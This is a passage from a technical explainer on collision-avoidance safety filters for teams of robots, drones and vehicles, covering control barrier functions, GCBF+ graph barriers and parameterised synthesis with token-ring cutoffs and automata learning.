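One remedy is to propose some sideways motion, which the filter allows because it doesn't bring the pair closer together. Gadipudi and colleagues include sideways motion in the controller that guides their training. But about 5 percent of robots still failed to reach their goals under the full filter in their hardest scenes, where three robots crossed among four obstacles.

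### When no action satisfies every constraint

Distance alone is not enough for cars and drones, as with the heavy vehicle mentioned earlier. Two drones 2 metres apart have h = 3 at any speed. If they fly towards each other at 2 m/s each and can brake at 1 m/s², each needs 2 metres to stop, so they will violate the 1-metre limit whatever they do.

A better barrier function takes the braking distance into account. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, required the speed at which two agents approach each other to stay below

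√(2(a_i + a_j)(d − D))

where a_i and a_j are the agents' maximum accelerations. For the two drones this gives 2 metres per second in total. At 1 metre per second each, they stop within half a metre each and end up exactly 1 metre apart. Cai and colleagues put this filter on learned agents, but they tested only two agents at a time, so their experiment could not reveal what happens in a larger group.

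A third agent can make the constraints incompatible. Suppose the orange robot is parked in a corridor, with the blue one 2 metres to its left and the green one 2 metres to its right. Both drive towards it at 1.7 metres per second. All three robots can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² and must stay at least 1 metre apart.

| Pair | Distance | Closing speed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and orange | 2 m | 1.7 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
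| Orange and green | 2 m | 1.7 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Blue and green | 4 m | 3.4 m/s | 3.46 m/s |

Every pair of robots is within its limit, but the three together can't stay safe. The blue robot needs 1.45 metres to stop and has only 1 metre to spare. The limit for blue and orange depends on orange being able to move right, out of blue's way, while the limit for orange and green depends on orange being able to move left. Even if blue and green brake as hard as they can, they stop 1.1 metres apart with orange between them, but the three robots need 2 metres.

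*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) calls such a state a leaky corner. It demonstrates one with simulated air taxis, which have to keep moving to stay in the air. Two aircraft avoided each other. When a third joined, each pair was still safe when considered separately, but the aircraft came too close even though all three tried to stay apart. Finding every leaky corner would require analysing the agents together, which becomes infeasible for the same reason as a joint shield.

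### Training agents to avoid crowded encounters

Choi and colleagues combine a filter for pairs of agents with a policy that learns to avoid meeting several at once. They call this layered safety.

The filter is built with reachability analysis, which works out in advance which states can lead to a collision. For each combination of relative position, heading and speeds, a computer calculates how close two aircraft will get if both do their best to stay apart. Subtracting the required separation from that distance gives a barrier function that respects the aircraft's limits on turning and braking. The computation took less than an hour on one graphics card and covers every pair of aircraft of the type modelled. When two aircraft meet, both solve the same optimisation problem, and each carries out its own part of the solution.

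A second computation assumes the other aircraft acts in the worst possible way. It gives a conflict range, the distance beyond which an agent can stay safe whatever the other does. For air taxis with a required separation of 2,200 feet, this range is 4,600 feet. Choi and colleagues proved that an agent's constraints are compatible if at most one other agent is within that range and every pair that includes the agent is safe. The agent can cooperate with the nearby one, and all the others can keep clear of it whatever it does.

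The policy learns to avoid having more than one other agent approach within conflict range at a time. Training penalises an agent when two or more others are within this range and getting closer. The filter is off for the first half of training so that agents can explore, and the required separation then grows gradually to its full value. If several neighbours come close anyway, the filter responds only to the most urgent one.

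In a drone simulation, policies trained with four drones controlled eight drones that had to cross between two lines. The layered method had no near-collisions, while a standard barrier filter had them in 8.8 percent of recorded moments. Choi and colleagues compared three ways of training air taxis, with 25 simulated episodes for each. Either eight aircraft merged into one route, or sixteen flew along two crossing routes.

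| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method clearly shortened journeys, but its safety benefit was less consistent. Near-collisions never fell to zero, and at the crossing they were almost as frequent as when training included no safety measures. Choi and colleagues say their guarantee holds only for pairs, because the proof covers one agent's constraints and doesn't rule out conflicts among its neighbours. The filter passes the reuse and cost tests, but it fails the guarantee test when a third agent comes close.

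### Braking as a shared fallback

The braking-distance rule fails in the corridor because it depends on orange moving in opposite directions for different neighbours. Xu and colleagues remove this conflict for vehicles that can stop by basing every constraint on the same fallback, in which every vehicle brakes as hard as it can while following its lane.

Before each action, the filter predicts where the vehicles would stop if they took one more step and then braked. It finds the smallest clearance along the way and limits how fast this can shrink from one step to the next. Braking immediately always meets the limit for every pair at once, so the filter always has an allowed action. Xu and colleagues call this property recursive feasibility. In the corridor, the filter predicts that blue would stop 0.55 metres from orange, so it would have slowed blue down earlier, to at most 1.41 metres per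 second at that distance.

An ordinary barrier condition that checks only one step ahead acts too late. For example, a car moving at 10 m/s towards a parked one covers 1 metre every 0.1 seconds. If the condition lets the gap shrink by up to 20 percent in that time, it doesn't require braking until the gap is down to 5 metres. But the car needs 8.3 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

The new condition must be split carefully because cars are rectangles that turn as they drive. Each half may be correct while the other car follows its fallback, but the two halves together may not ensure a safe distance when both cars depart from their fallbacks. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a direction for each predicted moment, along the shortest line between the two braking cars, and limit how far each car may depart from its own prediction in that direction. Cars that approach others get a larger share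 of the allowance. If one car is 10 metres behind another in the same lane, the rear car gets about 76 percent and the front car about 24 percent. Both cars can calculate these shares from a single broadcast of positions, speeds and routes.

The experiments used ten deliberately unsafe policies, with 16 vehicles on a map of a real roundabout and 12 on a map of a real intersection. Each filter ran for 60 simulated minutes in total. A fallback here means the filter switched a vehicle to full braking.

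| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 decisions | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step condition | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Braking prediction, simple half split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Full braking whenever an action fails the check | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Braking prediction, new split | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

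The one-step filter used the same vehicle shapes as the new filter, so its collisions came from checking too short a distance ahead. Every collision followed a step in which the filter's constraints had no solution, though most were with the edge of the lane rather than another vehicle. A version based on the barrier functions of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, which treat vehicles as discs, still had 0.47 collisions per kilometre.

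As traffic grew from 2 to 50 vehicles, the filter's average computing time per step rose from 3.3 to 8 milliseconds, far below the 100 available. A central version of the same filter exceeded that limit with 20 or more vehicles. Vehicles in dense traffic drive more slowly and need less room to stop, so even the vehicle with the most relevant neighbours had only 9 to 12 of them among 30 to 50 vehicles.

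This filter passes all three tests, but its assumptions are demanding. Every vehicle must run it, messages must arrive reliably and without delay, the vehicle model must be accurate, and the vehicles must start from a state in which braking is safe. The fallback must also end in a standstill, and an air taxi can't stop in flight.

Xu and colleagues also replayed recorded traffic from the roundabout, replacing all 1,264 human-driven vehicles with filtered ones. The median journey time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and there were no collisions. Part of the gain came because the filter has no right-of-way rule, so vehicles entered gaps that human drivers leave to others. Filtered vehicles entered ahead of circulating traffic about half the time when the next car was 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers entered that often only when it was 3.89 seconds away. The ride was much jerkier, and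 the test included no pedestrians or cyclists.

### Removing the filter after training

Gadipudi and colleagues use a central filter only during training, to keep the agents safe while they learn from it. Afterwards, each agent acts on what it senses nearby, without a filter or communication.

When the filter was switched off, a policy that had trained behind it with a standard learning algorithm collided in 98 percent of episodes. The filter had corrected the policy's unsafe proposals during training, so the policy was never exposed to their consequences. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore train the policy on the corrected actions. In a step they call distillation, they also generate artificial states in which agents are about to collide, use the filter to find the right action in each, and train the policy to imitate it.

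There is still a limit on how much damage the policy's errors can do. Suppose the policy lets h fall faster than the barrier condition permits, but never by more than ν. Then h can't drop below −ν/γ, because at that point the condition requires h to rise at rate ν, and an error of ν only cancels the rise. The errors therefore don't add up over time. In these experiments, γ was 3 per second and the filter kept an extra 0.2 metres between agents, so no two agents that control their velocity directly can collide if each one's error stays below 0.3 metres per second.

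But nothing enforces the distance limit once the filter is removed. Gadipudi and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability of a collision from the training error, but this bound assumes that the training states cover the situations the agents will meet. For agents with inertia, acting in steps of 0.05 seconds can use up nearly all the spare distance, so the evidence for their safety comes from tests.

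The agents that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, with one or three agents in the kinds of scene they had trained on. Pooled, these episodes are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1 in 600. Policies trained with three agents also controlled larger teams. They had no collisions with up to eight agents, but with twenty agents, 3.3 percent of episodes with random starting points and goals had a collision. In a harder test, where sixteen agents all crossed the centre of a circle, 7 to 8 percent of episodes had a collision, and the typical violation of the barrier condition was about eight times as large as in training scenes. Computing time stayed at 0.6 milliseconds per agent throughout.

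The network passes the reuse and compute tests, but it becomes less safe as the team grows. Rewarding the agents for reaching their goals also led to more collisions. With sixteen agents, when policies only imitated the filter, agents collided in 2 percent of episodes and 92.6 percent of agents reached their goals. When policies also learned from rewards, those figures rose to 7 percent and 99.6 percent.

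## Can a barrier learned with a few agents be used with a thousand?

Pairwise barrier functions can fail when a third agent comes close, because each one covers only two agents. A graph barrier function gives a single score to an agent's whole neighbourhood, so it can mark a state as unsafe even if every pair in it looks safe. Zhang, Garg and Fan introduced these functions in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), and trained a neural network to compute the score instead of writing the function by hand. Zhang, So and colleagues then proved in *GCBF+* (2024) that one valid graph barrier function can keep a team of any size safe. They trained their network with 8 agents and tested it with up to 1,024.

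### One network for every neighbourhood

In the graph, every agent is a node, and an edge connects it to every other agent within its sensing range. Its goal and the points where its laser scanner detects an obstacle are also nodes. Each edge carries the type and relative position of the node at the other end, plus its relative velocity if the vehicles have inertia.

One small network turns each edge into 128 numbers, and another gives the edge an importance rating. Softmax converts the ratings into positive weights that add up to one. The weighted sum of the edges' numbers is again 128 numbers, whether the agent has two neighbours or twelve. A last small network turns this sum into the score h. A separate network with the same overall structure outputs the agent's action, and every agent runs an identical copy of it, which takes up 1.5 megabytes.

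The method therefore passes the reuse test. It also passes the computation test as long as agents don't collide, because this limits how many can fit into one neighbourhood. In the GCBF+ experiments, agents had a radius of 0.05 and a range of 0.5, in arbitrary units of length. On a plane, at most 120 such agents fit into one neighbourhood without overlapping, however large the team is.

### The theorem for teams of any size

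A simple score, much cruder than a learned one, illustrates what the proof requires. For agents of this size, let

h = 0.92 − Σ (1 − 4d²)²

where the sum covers all neighbours within range and d is the distance to each. Two agents touch when their centres are 0.1 apart. A neighbour at that distance contributes 0.9216, which makes the score negative on its own. If every agent's score is at least zero, no agents are touching.

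A neighbour enters or leaves sensing range at a distance of 0.5, where its contribution to the score and the slope of that contribution are both zero, so the score doesn't jump. If every neighbour within range instead took a flat 0.3 off the score, an agent with a score of 0.2 would drop to −0.1 as soon as a neighbour came into range, even though no agent had broken the limit on how fast h may fall.

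The theorem of Zhang and colleagues has the following conditions, written here with the linear limit −γh used in the experiments:

- Some policy that uses only local information satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh for every agent at once. It must do so in every state and within the limits of the motors. The rate dh/dt includes the movement of the neighbours, who follow the same kind of policy.
- A node at the edge of sensing range or beyond has no effect on the value of h, and small movements of that node don't change h either.
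- At every team size, non-negative scores for all agents imply that nobody is colliding.
- All agents start with non-negative scores.
- The actions actually taken satisfy the rate condition for all agents at all times, and they vary with the state without sudden jumps.

If all of this holds, the agents never collide, however many there are. The proof divides time into intervals in which no agent's list of neighbours changes. Within an interval, the usual barrier argument shows that every score stays at or above zero. When a list changes, the second condition ensures that the score does not jump, so the next interval also starts with non-negative scores.

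The 2023 theorem covered only one team size because Zhang and colleagues gave the barrier function h one input slot for every agent and filled the slots of distant agents with constants. A barrier for 16 agents and a barrier for 1,000 were therefore different functions, and a proof about one didn't apply to the other, although the neural network could run with either number. GCBF+ gives h only as many slots as a safe neighbourhood can fill, which depends on the agents' size and sensors. The 2023 definition also had no condition for the edge of sensing range.

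Zhang and colleagues call their theorem the first proof that a single barrier function can cover teams of any size. The pairwise rule already covers teams of any size if the agents can stop instantly. The theorem also allows for vehicles with inertia, but it assumes that a suitable function and policy exist. Its first condition already refers to large teams, so it doesn't show that safety with 8 agents implies safety with 1,000.

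An agent's score depends on its neighbours' actions, which depend on the neighbours' own neighbours, so agents more than two sensing ranges away don't affect it. On a plane without obstacles, at most 440 agents of the size used in the experiments fit within that distance. A complete check of groups of up to 440 would therefore settle whether the first condition holds for every larger team. Training with 8 agents covers much smaller groups, because no agent ever has more than seven others around it.

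### How GCBF+ trains the barrier and the policy

Training starts from a nominal controller, a simple hand-written rule that steers an agent to its goal and ignores collisions. The software runs the current policy on eight simulated agents and records the situations they get into.

The software then labels each of these situations unsafe if an agent is colliding, and safe if the current policy can continue for a fixed number of steps without a collision. It leaves the rest unlabelled, because a collision may already be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues used 32 steps, or about one second, for vehicles with inertia. They found that 4 steps made the agents less safe. With 64 steps no agent collided, but only 98 percent reached their goals in the training time allowed.

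Three terms in the training loss correspond to conditions of the theorem. Each is zero if the condition holds by a margin of 0.02 and grows with the size of the violation:

- in safe situations: max(0, 0.02 − h)
- in unsafe situations: max(0, 0.02 + h)
- in all situations: max(0, 0.02 − dh/dt − γh)

For example, suppose γ is 1 per second and a safe situation has a score of 0.5 that is falling by 0.6 per second. The first term is zero, but the third is 0.02 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.12. Training can reduce the third term by changing either the score or the actions, so the barrier and the policy adapt to each other. These actions include the neighbours', since their movement also affects dh/dt.

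A fourth term trains the policy to make progress. A central quadratic program takes the nominal actions of all agents and finds the closest joint action that satisfies every agent's barrier condition under the latest h, and the policy learns to imitate that action. In the 2023 method, the policy imitated the nominal controller directly. Since that controller drives straight at other agents, the policy could satisfy this term only by giving up some safety. In GCBF+, all four terms can reach zero together.

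Training the agents together matters because each one has to anticipate the others. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested a hand-written barrier in which every agent assumed that its neighbours would follow their nominal controllers. The share of agents that avoided collisions fell from 94.5 percent in a team of 16 to 55 percent in a team of 128. A centralized version kept every agent safe, but it was too slow for a team of 128.

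After training, GCBF+ no longer uses the quadratic program. The network adds a correction to the nominal controller's proposal, as a filter would, but nothing checks the corrected action. The same is true of the policy that Gadipudi and colleagues distilled from a filter. The 2023 method did check the nominal controller's action, and an agent switched to the learned policy only when that action violated the barrier condition. In both methods the proposals came from hand-written controllers, so the experiments don't show how well the networks would correct a learned policy.

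### Where the trained network falls short of the theorem

The theorem requires the conditions to hold in every state, but training only tests them in sampled states. Suppose h and its rate of change are smooth enough that if the conditions hold with a margin of 0.02 at one sample, they also hold in every state whose coordinates each differ from the sample's by less than 0.02. If each coordinate ranges over one unit, 25 samples cover one coordinate. An agent with one neighbour has four relative coordinates on a plane, two for position and two for velocity, and covering them would take about 390,000 samples. With seven neighbours there are 28 coordinates, which would take about 10³⁹ samples. Nearly all crowded situations therefore remain untested even when the training loss is zero.

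Software can sometimes prove that a network satisfies a condition everywhere, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Zhang and colleagues think such a proof would be difficult, if not impossible, for their policy.

The condition at the edge of sensing range also holds only approximately. The importance weights of neighbours came close to zero there, although nothing required this. However, softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero from finite ratings, so a neighbour's arrival can still cause a small jump. Multiplying each contribution by a factor that falls to zero at the edge, as in the simple score above, would remove the jump.

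The proof also assumes continuous control, while the simulated vehicles act every 0.03 seconds. If γ is 100 per second, the condition lets h fall at a rate of 100h, so in one step h can drop by three times its value and go below zero. This fits the experiments, in which values of γ between 0.1 and 10 gave similar results, but 100 made the agents less safe. Even a hand-written rule based on braking distance, with full braking as its fallback, fell just short of 100 percent safety in the same simulations. Zhang and colleagues suspect the time steps were responsible there too.

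### More agents or more crowding?

If the available space grows with the team, each agent still has about as many neighbours as before, but if the space stays the same, the network receives more crowded neighbourhoods than those it trained on. The GCBF+ experiments included both cases. The last column below is calculated from the published dimensions, assuming agents are spread evenly and ignoring the edges of the area.

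| Setting | Agents | Side of area | Agents per unit of area or volume | Average neighbours in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, plane | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Crowding test, simple vehicles | 1,024 | 8 | 16 | 12.6 |
| Crowding test, cars | 1,024 | 16 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Obstacle test, plane | 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Training, drones | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crowding test, drones | 1,024 | 4 | 16 | 8.4 |
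| Obstacle test, drones | 1,024 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the obstacle tests with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, more than 98 percent of agents reached their goals without a collision. Each agent's neighbourhood was about as crowded as in training, and obstacles were sparser.

The crowding tests were much harder. On average, an agent among 1,024 simple vehicles had more neighbours than any agent could have had in training. Zhang and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of agents avoided collisions in teams of over 1,000, so up to about 200 agents in a team of 1,024 could have collided. A valid barrier would have prevented every collision, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. Some agents may also have started outside the certified region, because the starting positions were random.

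The other methods did worse overall in these tests. InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method with a penalty for collisions, brought nearly all agents to their goals but let many more collide. For the most realistic drones, the share of agents that arrived safely was 45 percentage points higher with GCBF+ than with InforMARL. A controller that predicted each neighbour's path from its current speed also became unsafe as the area filled up. Cautious hand-written pairwise barriers were about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer agents reached their goals. The computer used for the tests could simulate these pairwise barriers with at most 256 agents, and central filters with at most 32.

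GCBF+ also became worse at reaching goals in dense traffic, because the nominal controller can't resolve deadlocks. About 90 percent of 1,024 simple vehicles with inertia reached their goals within ten times the time the nominal controller would have taken if collisions were ignored.

The 2023 tests by Zhang and colleagues, who trained on 16 agents, best isolate the effect of team size. When they enlarged the area to keep the density constant, success still fell as the team grew, because the agents' goals were further away and each agent met more others on the way. When they also limited every journey to 4 units of length, success stayed above 97 percent in all three environments, with up to 1,024 ground vehicles or 4,096 drones. The number of agents alone thus made little difference to the network's performance, as long as each agent had the same number of encounters.

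Even if the collision rate per agent stays steady, a larger team has more collisions. In the same kind of test with a more realistic drone model, 100 percent of drones stayed safe in teams of 16 and 99.3 percent in teams of 128, or an average of about one collided drone per run.

Hardware tests used at most eight small drones. Six drones exchanged positions in 32 trials without a collision, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9 percent per trial.

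### Barriers that ignore direction

A neighbour approaching from the north is as dangerous as one approaching from the east, but an ordinary network has to learn this from examples. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, build this symmetry into the network. The network converts the surroundings into the agent's own frame of reference, computes the score or the action, and rotates the action back into the original frame. Shifting or rotating the whole scene therefore leaves the score unchanged, and the action rotates with the scene. For drones, the rotation must be about the vertical axis, because gravity makes up and down different.

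Bousias and colleagues trained several methods on 8 drones in a cube with sides of length 2. They then tested them without further training in a cube with sides of length 4, with 50 episodes for each team size. The results for the two earlier methods show how safety changed with crowding:

| Drones | Density compared with training | 2023 method, safe | GCBF+, safe | GCBF+, reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
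| 8 | one eighth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | one quarter | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | the same | 87.7% | 96.5% | 100% |
| 128 | 2 times | 73.9% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| 256 | 4 times | 52.1% | 88.8% | 98.7% |
| 512 | 8 times | 31.6% | 77.8% | 96.2% |

With the symmetry built in, GCBF+ kept 98.8 percent of drones safe in a team of 64 and about 90 percent in a team of 512. Collisions per drone in the largest team fell from about 1.5 to 0.5.

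The symmetry helped much less when the policy imitated the unfiltered nominal controller, as in the 2023 method. In that case, only 33.1 percent of 512 drones stayed safe, barely more than without the symmetry. Most of the improvement over the 2023 method therefore came from training on filtered actions. With symmetry, one training scene also covers all its rotated copies, but rotating a scene with three neighbours never produces one with ten, so the training data still lacks crowded neighbourhoods.

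Researchers now also use GCBF+ in larger systems, such as the planner in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which relies on it to avoid collisions. The paper's analysis of large teams covers only encounters between agents, because obstacles are known to cause deadlocks.

Other researchers have returned to optimisation at runtime. In *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026) argue that learned distributed controllers scale well but lack formal guarantees when unforeseen disturbances occur or the connections between agents change. Their added safety layer uses a model to predict the agents' behaviour, and guarantees that the team can return to a safe state if a change makes it temporarily unsafe. They tested it in simulation and on a platoon of miniature race cars.

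## Can one filter be proved correct for every number of agents?

The theorem for graph barriers covers teams of every size, but it assumes someone has already found a valid barrier. Parameterised synthesis tries to produce a controller and its proof together. An engineer describes one component, how components connect, and a property that must hold for any number of components. Software then searches for one controller that satisfies the property.

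*Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) uses the example of an arbiter, which shares a resource among any number of clients. The arbiter must eventually grant every request and must never give two grants at once. Tools could already build arbiters for a fixed number of clients, but the time and memory this took rose steeply with the number of clients.

An arbiter can serve as a runtime filter if learned policies make the requests and a grant is permission to act. The arbiter's correctness proof covers every possible sequence of requests, so it holds for any policy.

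### A line of transmitters

Suppose learned agents control radio transmitters along a road, and two neighbouring transmitters interfere if both are on. A local filter that lets an agent switch on only if its neighbours are off can fail, because two neighbours that are both off can switch on in the same step, just as the blue and orange robots could both drive into cell 4.

A turn-taking rule prevents this. With the agents numbered in order along the line, odd-numbered agents may switch on only in odd steps and even-numbered agents only in even steps. Any agent may switch off at any time. If two neighbours are both on after some step, one of them was not allowed to switch on in that step, so it must have been on before. The other was either on before as well, in which case the line was already unsafe, or it switched on next to an active neighbour, which its filter forbids. A line that is safe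 before a step is therefore still safe after it.

This proof does not depend on the length of the line. Each filter needs only its neighbours' states and a shared clock, so the rule passes all three tests. But an agent may have to wait one step for its turn.

The rule also has a cutoff, a size c such that correctness at c implies correctness at every larger size. Here c is 2. Any violation in a longer line involves two neighbours, and those two could make the same moves without the rest of the line, because they would have fewer neighbours to wait for. A line of two has three safe configurations and two kinds of step, so checking six cases is enough for every length. The platoon allowed a similar shortcut, since each link could be checked separately.

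### Cutoffs in token rings

Jacobs and Bloem arrange identical controllers in a ring. One of them holds a token and can pass it to the next. If each controller grants requests only while it holds the token, no two controllers can grant requests at the same time.

A theorem by Emerson and Namjoshi gives the cutoffs for such rings. The controllers that a property doesn't mention affect the mentioned ones only by delaying the token. One controller can delay it as long as a hundred can, so one controller can replace all those in a gap between mentioned controllers.

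| The property concerns | Controllers mentioned | Gaps around the ring | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two neighbours | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Any two controllers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two neighbours and any third | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The property "every request is eventually granted" concerns one controller at a time, so checking it in rings of one and two controllers proves it for rings of every size. Proving that no two grants ever coincide requires checking rings of up to four, because this property concerns any two controllers.

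The theorem holds only if all controllers are identical, the token carries no data, and every controller eventually passes it on. The property also can't refer to the next step, because that would make it possible to count steps. For example, "the token returns within ten steps" can be true in a ring of four controllers but false in a ring of forty. Filters for physical machines often need time limits of this kind, like the three-second rule for the water tank's valve.

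The word "eventually" also sets no limit on how long an agent waits. If each agent keeps the token for a tenth of a second, an agent in a ring of 1,000 gets a turn every 100 seconds. The controller still passes all three tests, but it may be too restrictive to be useful.

Some other kinds of system also have cutoffs. *Reactive Synthesis* (Khalimov, 2018) proves them for guarded systems, where a controller may act only if others are, or are not, in certain states. The thesis also makes the token-ring method several orders of magnitude faster and uses it to build an arbiter for AMBA, an industrial protocol, that works for any number of clients. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) gives a technique for finding cutoffs in a class of multi-agent systems and demonstrates it on a robotic example. The technique checks agents that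 have already been designed and does not construct a controller.

### Why no algorithm works in every case

A cutoff result covers one kind of system, and no method can cover them all. A line of agents can imitate a computer if each agent stores one cell of the memory and updates it by looking at its neighbours. Suppose the safety property is that the program never halts. A program that halts uses only a finite amount of memory, so it would halt on a long enough line and violate the property. The property therefore holds at every length exactly when the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Software can still check any single length, as Chen, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)*.

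Finding a controller can be undecidable even where checking one is decidable. In a token ring, the cutoff reduces the check to a few small rings, but Jacobs and Bloem proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a suitable controller exists if the property relates two or more controllers. Their proof again uses a program that may or may not halt. Two controllers must each print the program's successive steps, but neither receives the other's output or any sign of which is ahead. The property compares their outputs, so they can satisfy it only if both run the program correctly. It also requires the program to halt eventually, so a suitable finite controller exists only if the program halts. The question is decidable for properties of a single controller.

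In practice, Jacobs and Bloem's software searches for controllers up to a size limit, then raises the limit. The search will eventually find a suitable controller if one exists, but it may never end if none does. While it is still running, an engineer can't tell whether there is a controller to find.

### Winning regions for every length

An ordinary shield stores its winning region as a table for a fixed number of agents. In *Parameterized Synthesis with Safety Properties*, Markgraf, Hong and colleagues (2020) look for a winning region that covers every number of agents. They write each configuration as a word. For the transmitters, the word has one letter per agent, 1 for on and 0 for off, so 01001 describes five transmitters with the second and fifth on.

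A small automaton can then recognise the safe words. It reads a word from left to right and is always in one of three states:

- the last transmitter was off, or there was none
- the last transmitter was on
- two neighbours were both on, so the word is unsafe

Ten transmitters have 1,024 configurations, of which 144 are safe. Ten thousand transmitters have about 10³⁰¹⁰ configurations, too many to store in a table, but the automaton can check any one of them with ten thousand look-ups.

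A second automaton describes the moves by reading the old and new words together, one pair of letters at a time. If the first of two transmitters switches on and the other stays off, the automaton reads (0,1) and then (0,0). The simultaneous switch that made the obvious filter fail is (0,1) followed by (0,1). The proof covers every team size, but the old and new words must have the same length, so no agent can join or leave during a run.

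Markgraf and colleagues treat safety as a game between the filter and its environment, as in an ordinary shield computation. A set W of words serves as a winning region, though perhaps not the largest one, if it meets four conditions:

- W contains every starting configuration.
- W contains no unsafe configuration.
- When it is the filter's turn, at least one move stays in W.
- When it is the environment's turn, every move stays in W.

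For the transmitters, the learned policies are the environment. They request changes, and the filter decides which to grant. The filter can always refuse every request, so every safe word belongs to the largest winning region.

### Learning the region from small teams

The marking procedure used for the corridor would have to run separately for every length. Markgraf and colleagues instead use L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an automaton from answers to queries. A learner program proposes automata, and a teacher program answers two kinds of query.

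To answer a membership query, the teacher determines whether a particular word is winning. The word's length never changes, so only finitely many configurations can follow, and the teacher solves an ordinary safety game for that number of agents. To answer an equivalence query, the teacher determines whether a proposed automaton is correct by running the automata side by side and checking the four conditions. The automata have only finitely many combinations of states, so this check covers all lengths at once.

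The transmitters need only two proposals. The words below leave out the letters that would record requests and turns.

1. The learner finds that the empty word, 0 and 1 are all winning, and proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything.
2. The teacher finds that this automaton accepts the unsafe word 11 and returns that word as a counterexample.
3. The learner compares beginnings. Adding a 1 to the empty word is safe, but adding a 1 to the word 1 is not, so the automaton needs different states for the two. Further membership queries produce the three states listed above.
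4. The teacher checks the four conditions again, finds no violation, and the loop stops.

None of these membership queries involves more than four transmitters, but the final check proves the result for every length.

There are often several valid regions. The teacher answers membership queries according to the largest one, but accepts any automaton that meets the four conditions. The loop ends after at most k proposals if an automaton with k states can describe the largest region, but may run forever if no automaton can.

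The experiments covered nine games, and the tool solved all of them in a total of 20.82 seconds.

| Game | What varies | Time | States in the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control unit | number of power plants | 0.40 s | 3 |
| Resource allocation | number of processes | 0.65 s | 4 |
| Diagonal | size of the grid | 0.68 s | 3 |
| Solitary box | size of the grid | 1.14 s | 4 |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | size of the grid | 1.21 s | 3 |
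| Box | size of the grid | 1.62 s | 5 |
| Nim | size of the piles | 3.64 s | 4 |
| Evasion | size of the grid | 4.77 s | 11 |
| Follow | size of the grid | 6.71 s | 16 |

The best of three rival tools solved eight games in 36.91 seconds. Only the first two games in the table vary the number of components. In the control unit game, a controller cools power plants while the environment heats them, and none may reach a critical temperature. In the resource allocation game, a controller moves a token between processes, and no process may be in its critical section without the token. The other games involve piles of chips or at most two robots, so the experiments provide little evidence about large teams of interacting robots. Markgraf and colleagues also found that the tool slowed down by a factor of up to five or ten when the winning strategy wasn't apparent from small cases.

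The same kind of learning can check a rule written by hand. Chen and colleagues used it on standard protocols, including Herman's protocol, in which processes in a ring hold tokens and two tokens vanish when they meet. The ring starts with an odd number of tokens and must never lose them all. Tokens vanish only in pairs, so their number stays odd and can't reach zero. An automaton with two states, one for odd and one for even, can express this proof for rings of every size.

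Newer research extends this approach to verification. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) looks for regions of this kind to prove, for instance, that two tokens can't end up in the same position on a line of any length. *Computing Inductive Invariants of Regular Abstraction Frameworks* (2024) replaces the exact question with an approximate one that an algorithm can always answer, though the memory required may grow exponentially with the size of the description.

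### From a winning region to a shield

The rule Alshiekh and colleagues use to turn a winning region into a shield also works when an automaton describes the region, but a large team has too many joint actions to try one by one.

Suppose all ten transmitters are off and every policy requests to switch on. From 1,024 possible answers, the filter must choose a safe one with as few refusals as possible. It can do this in one pass along the line, keeping only two partial answers at each point, the best one that ends in "on" and the best one that ends in "off". It then grants five requests. The work per agent is the same for ten thousand transmitters, so this filter passes all three tests. However, a central computer has to collect every request and process the whole line before any agent can act, and this delay grows with the team. The turn-taking rule avoids the delay because each agent decides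 for itself.

Nobody appears to have published a shield for learned policies that is proved correct for any number of agents, although related work may exist under another name. The closest match may be *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell. It presents a method for verifying systems with any number of identical agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. But a conventional program chooses the agents' actions, and the method checks the system in advance instead of correcting actions at runtime.

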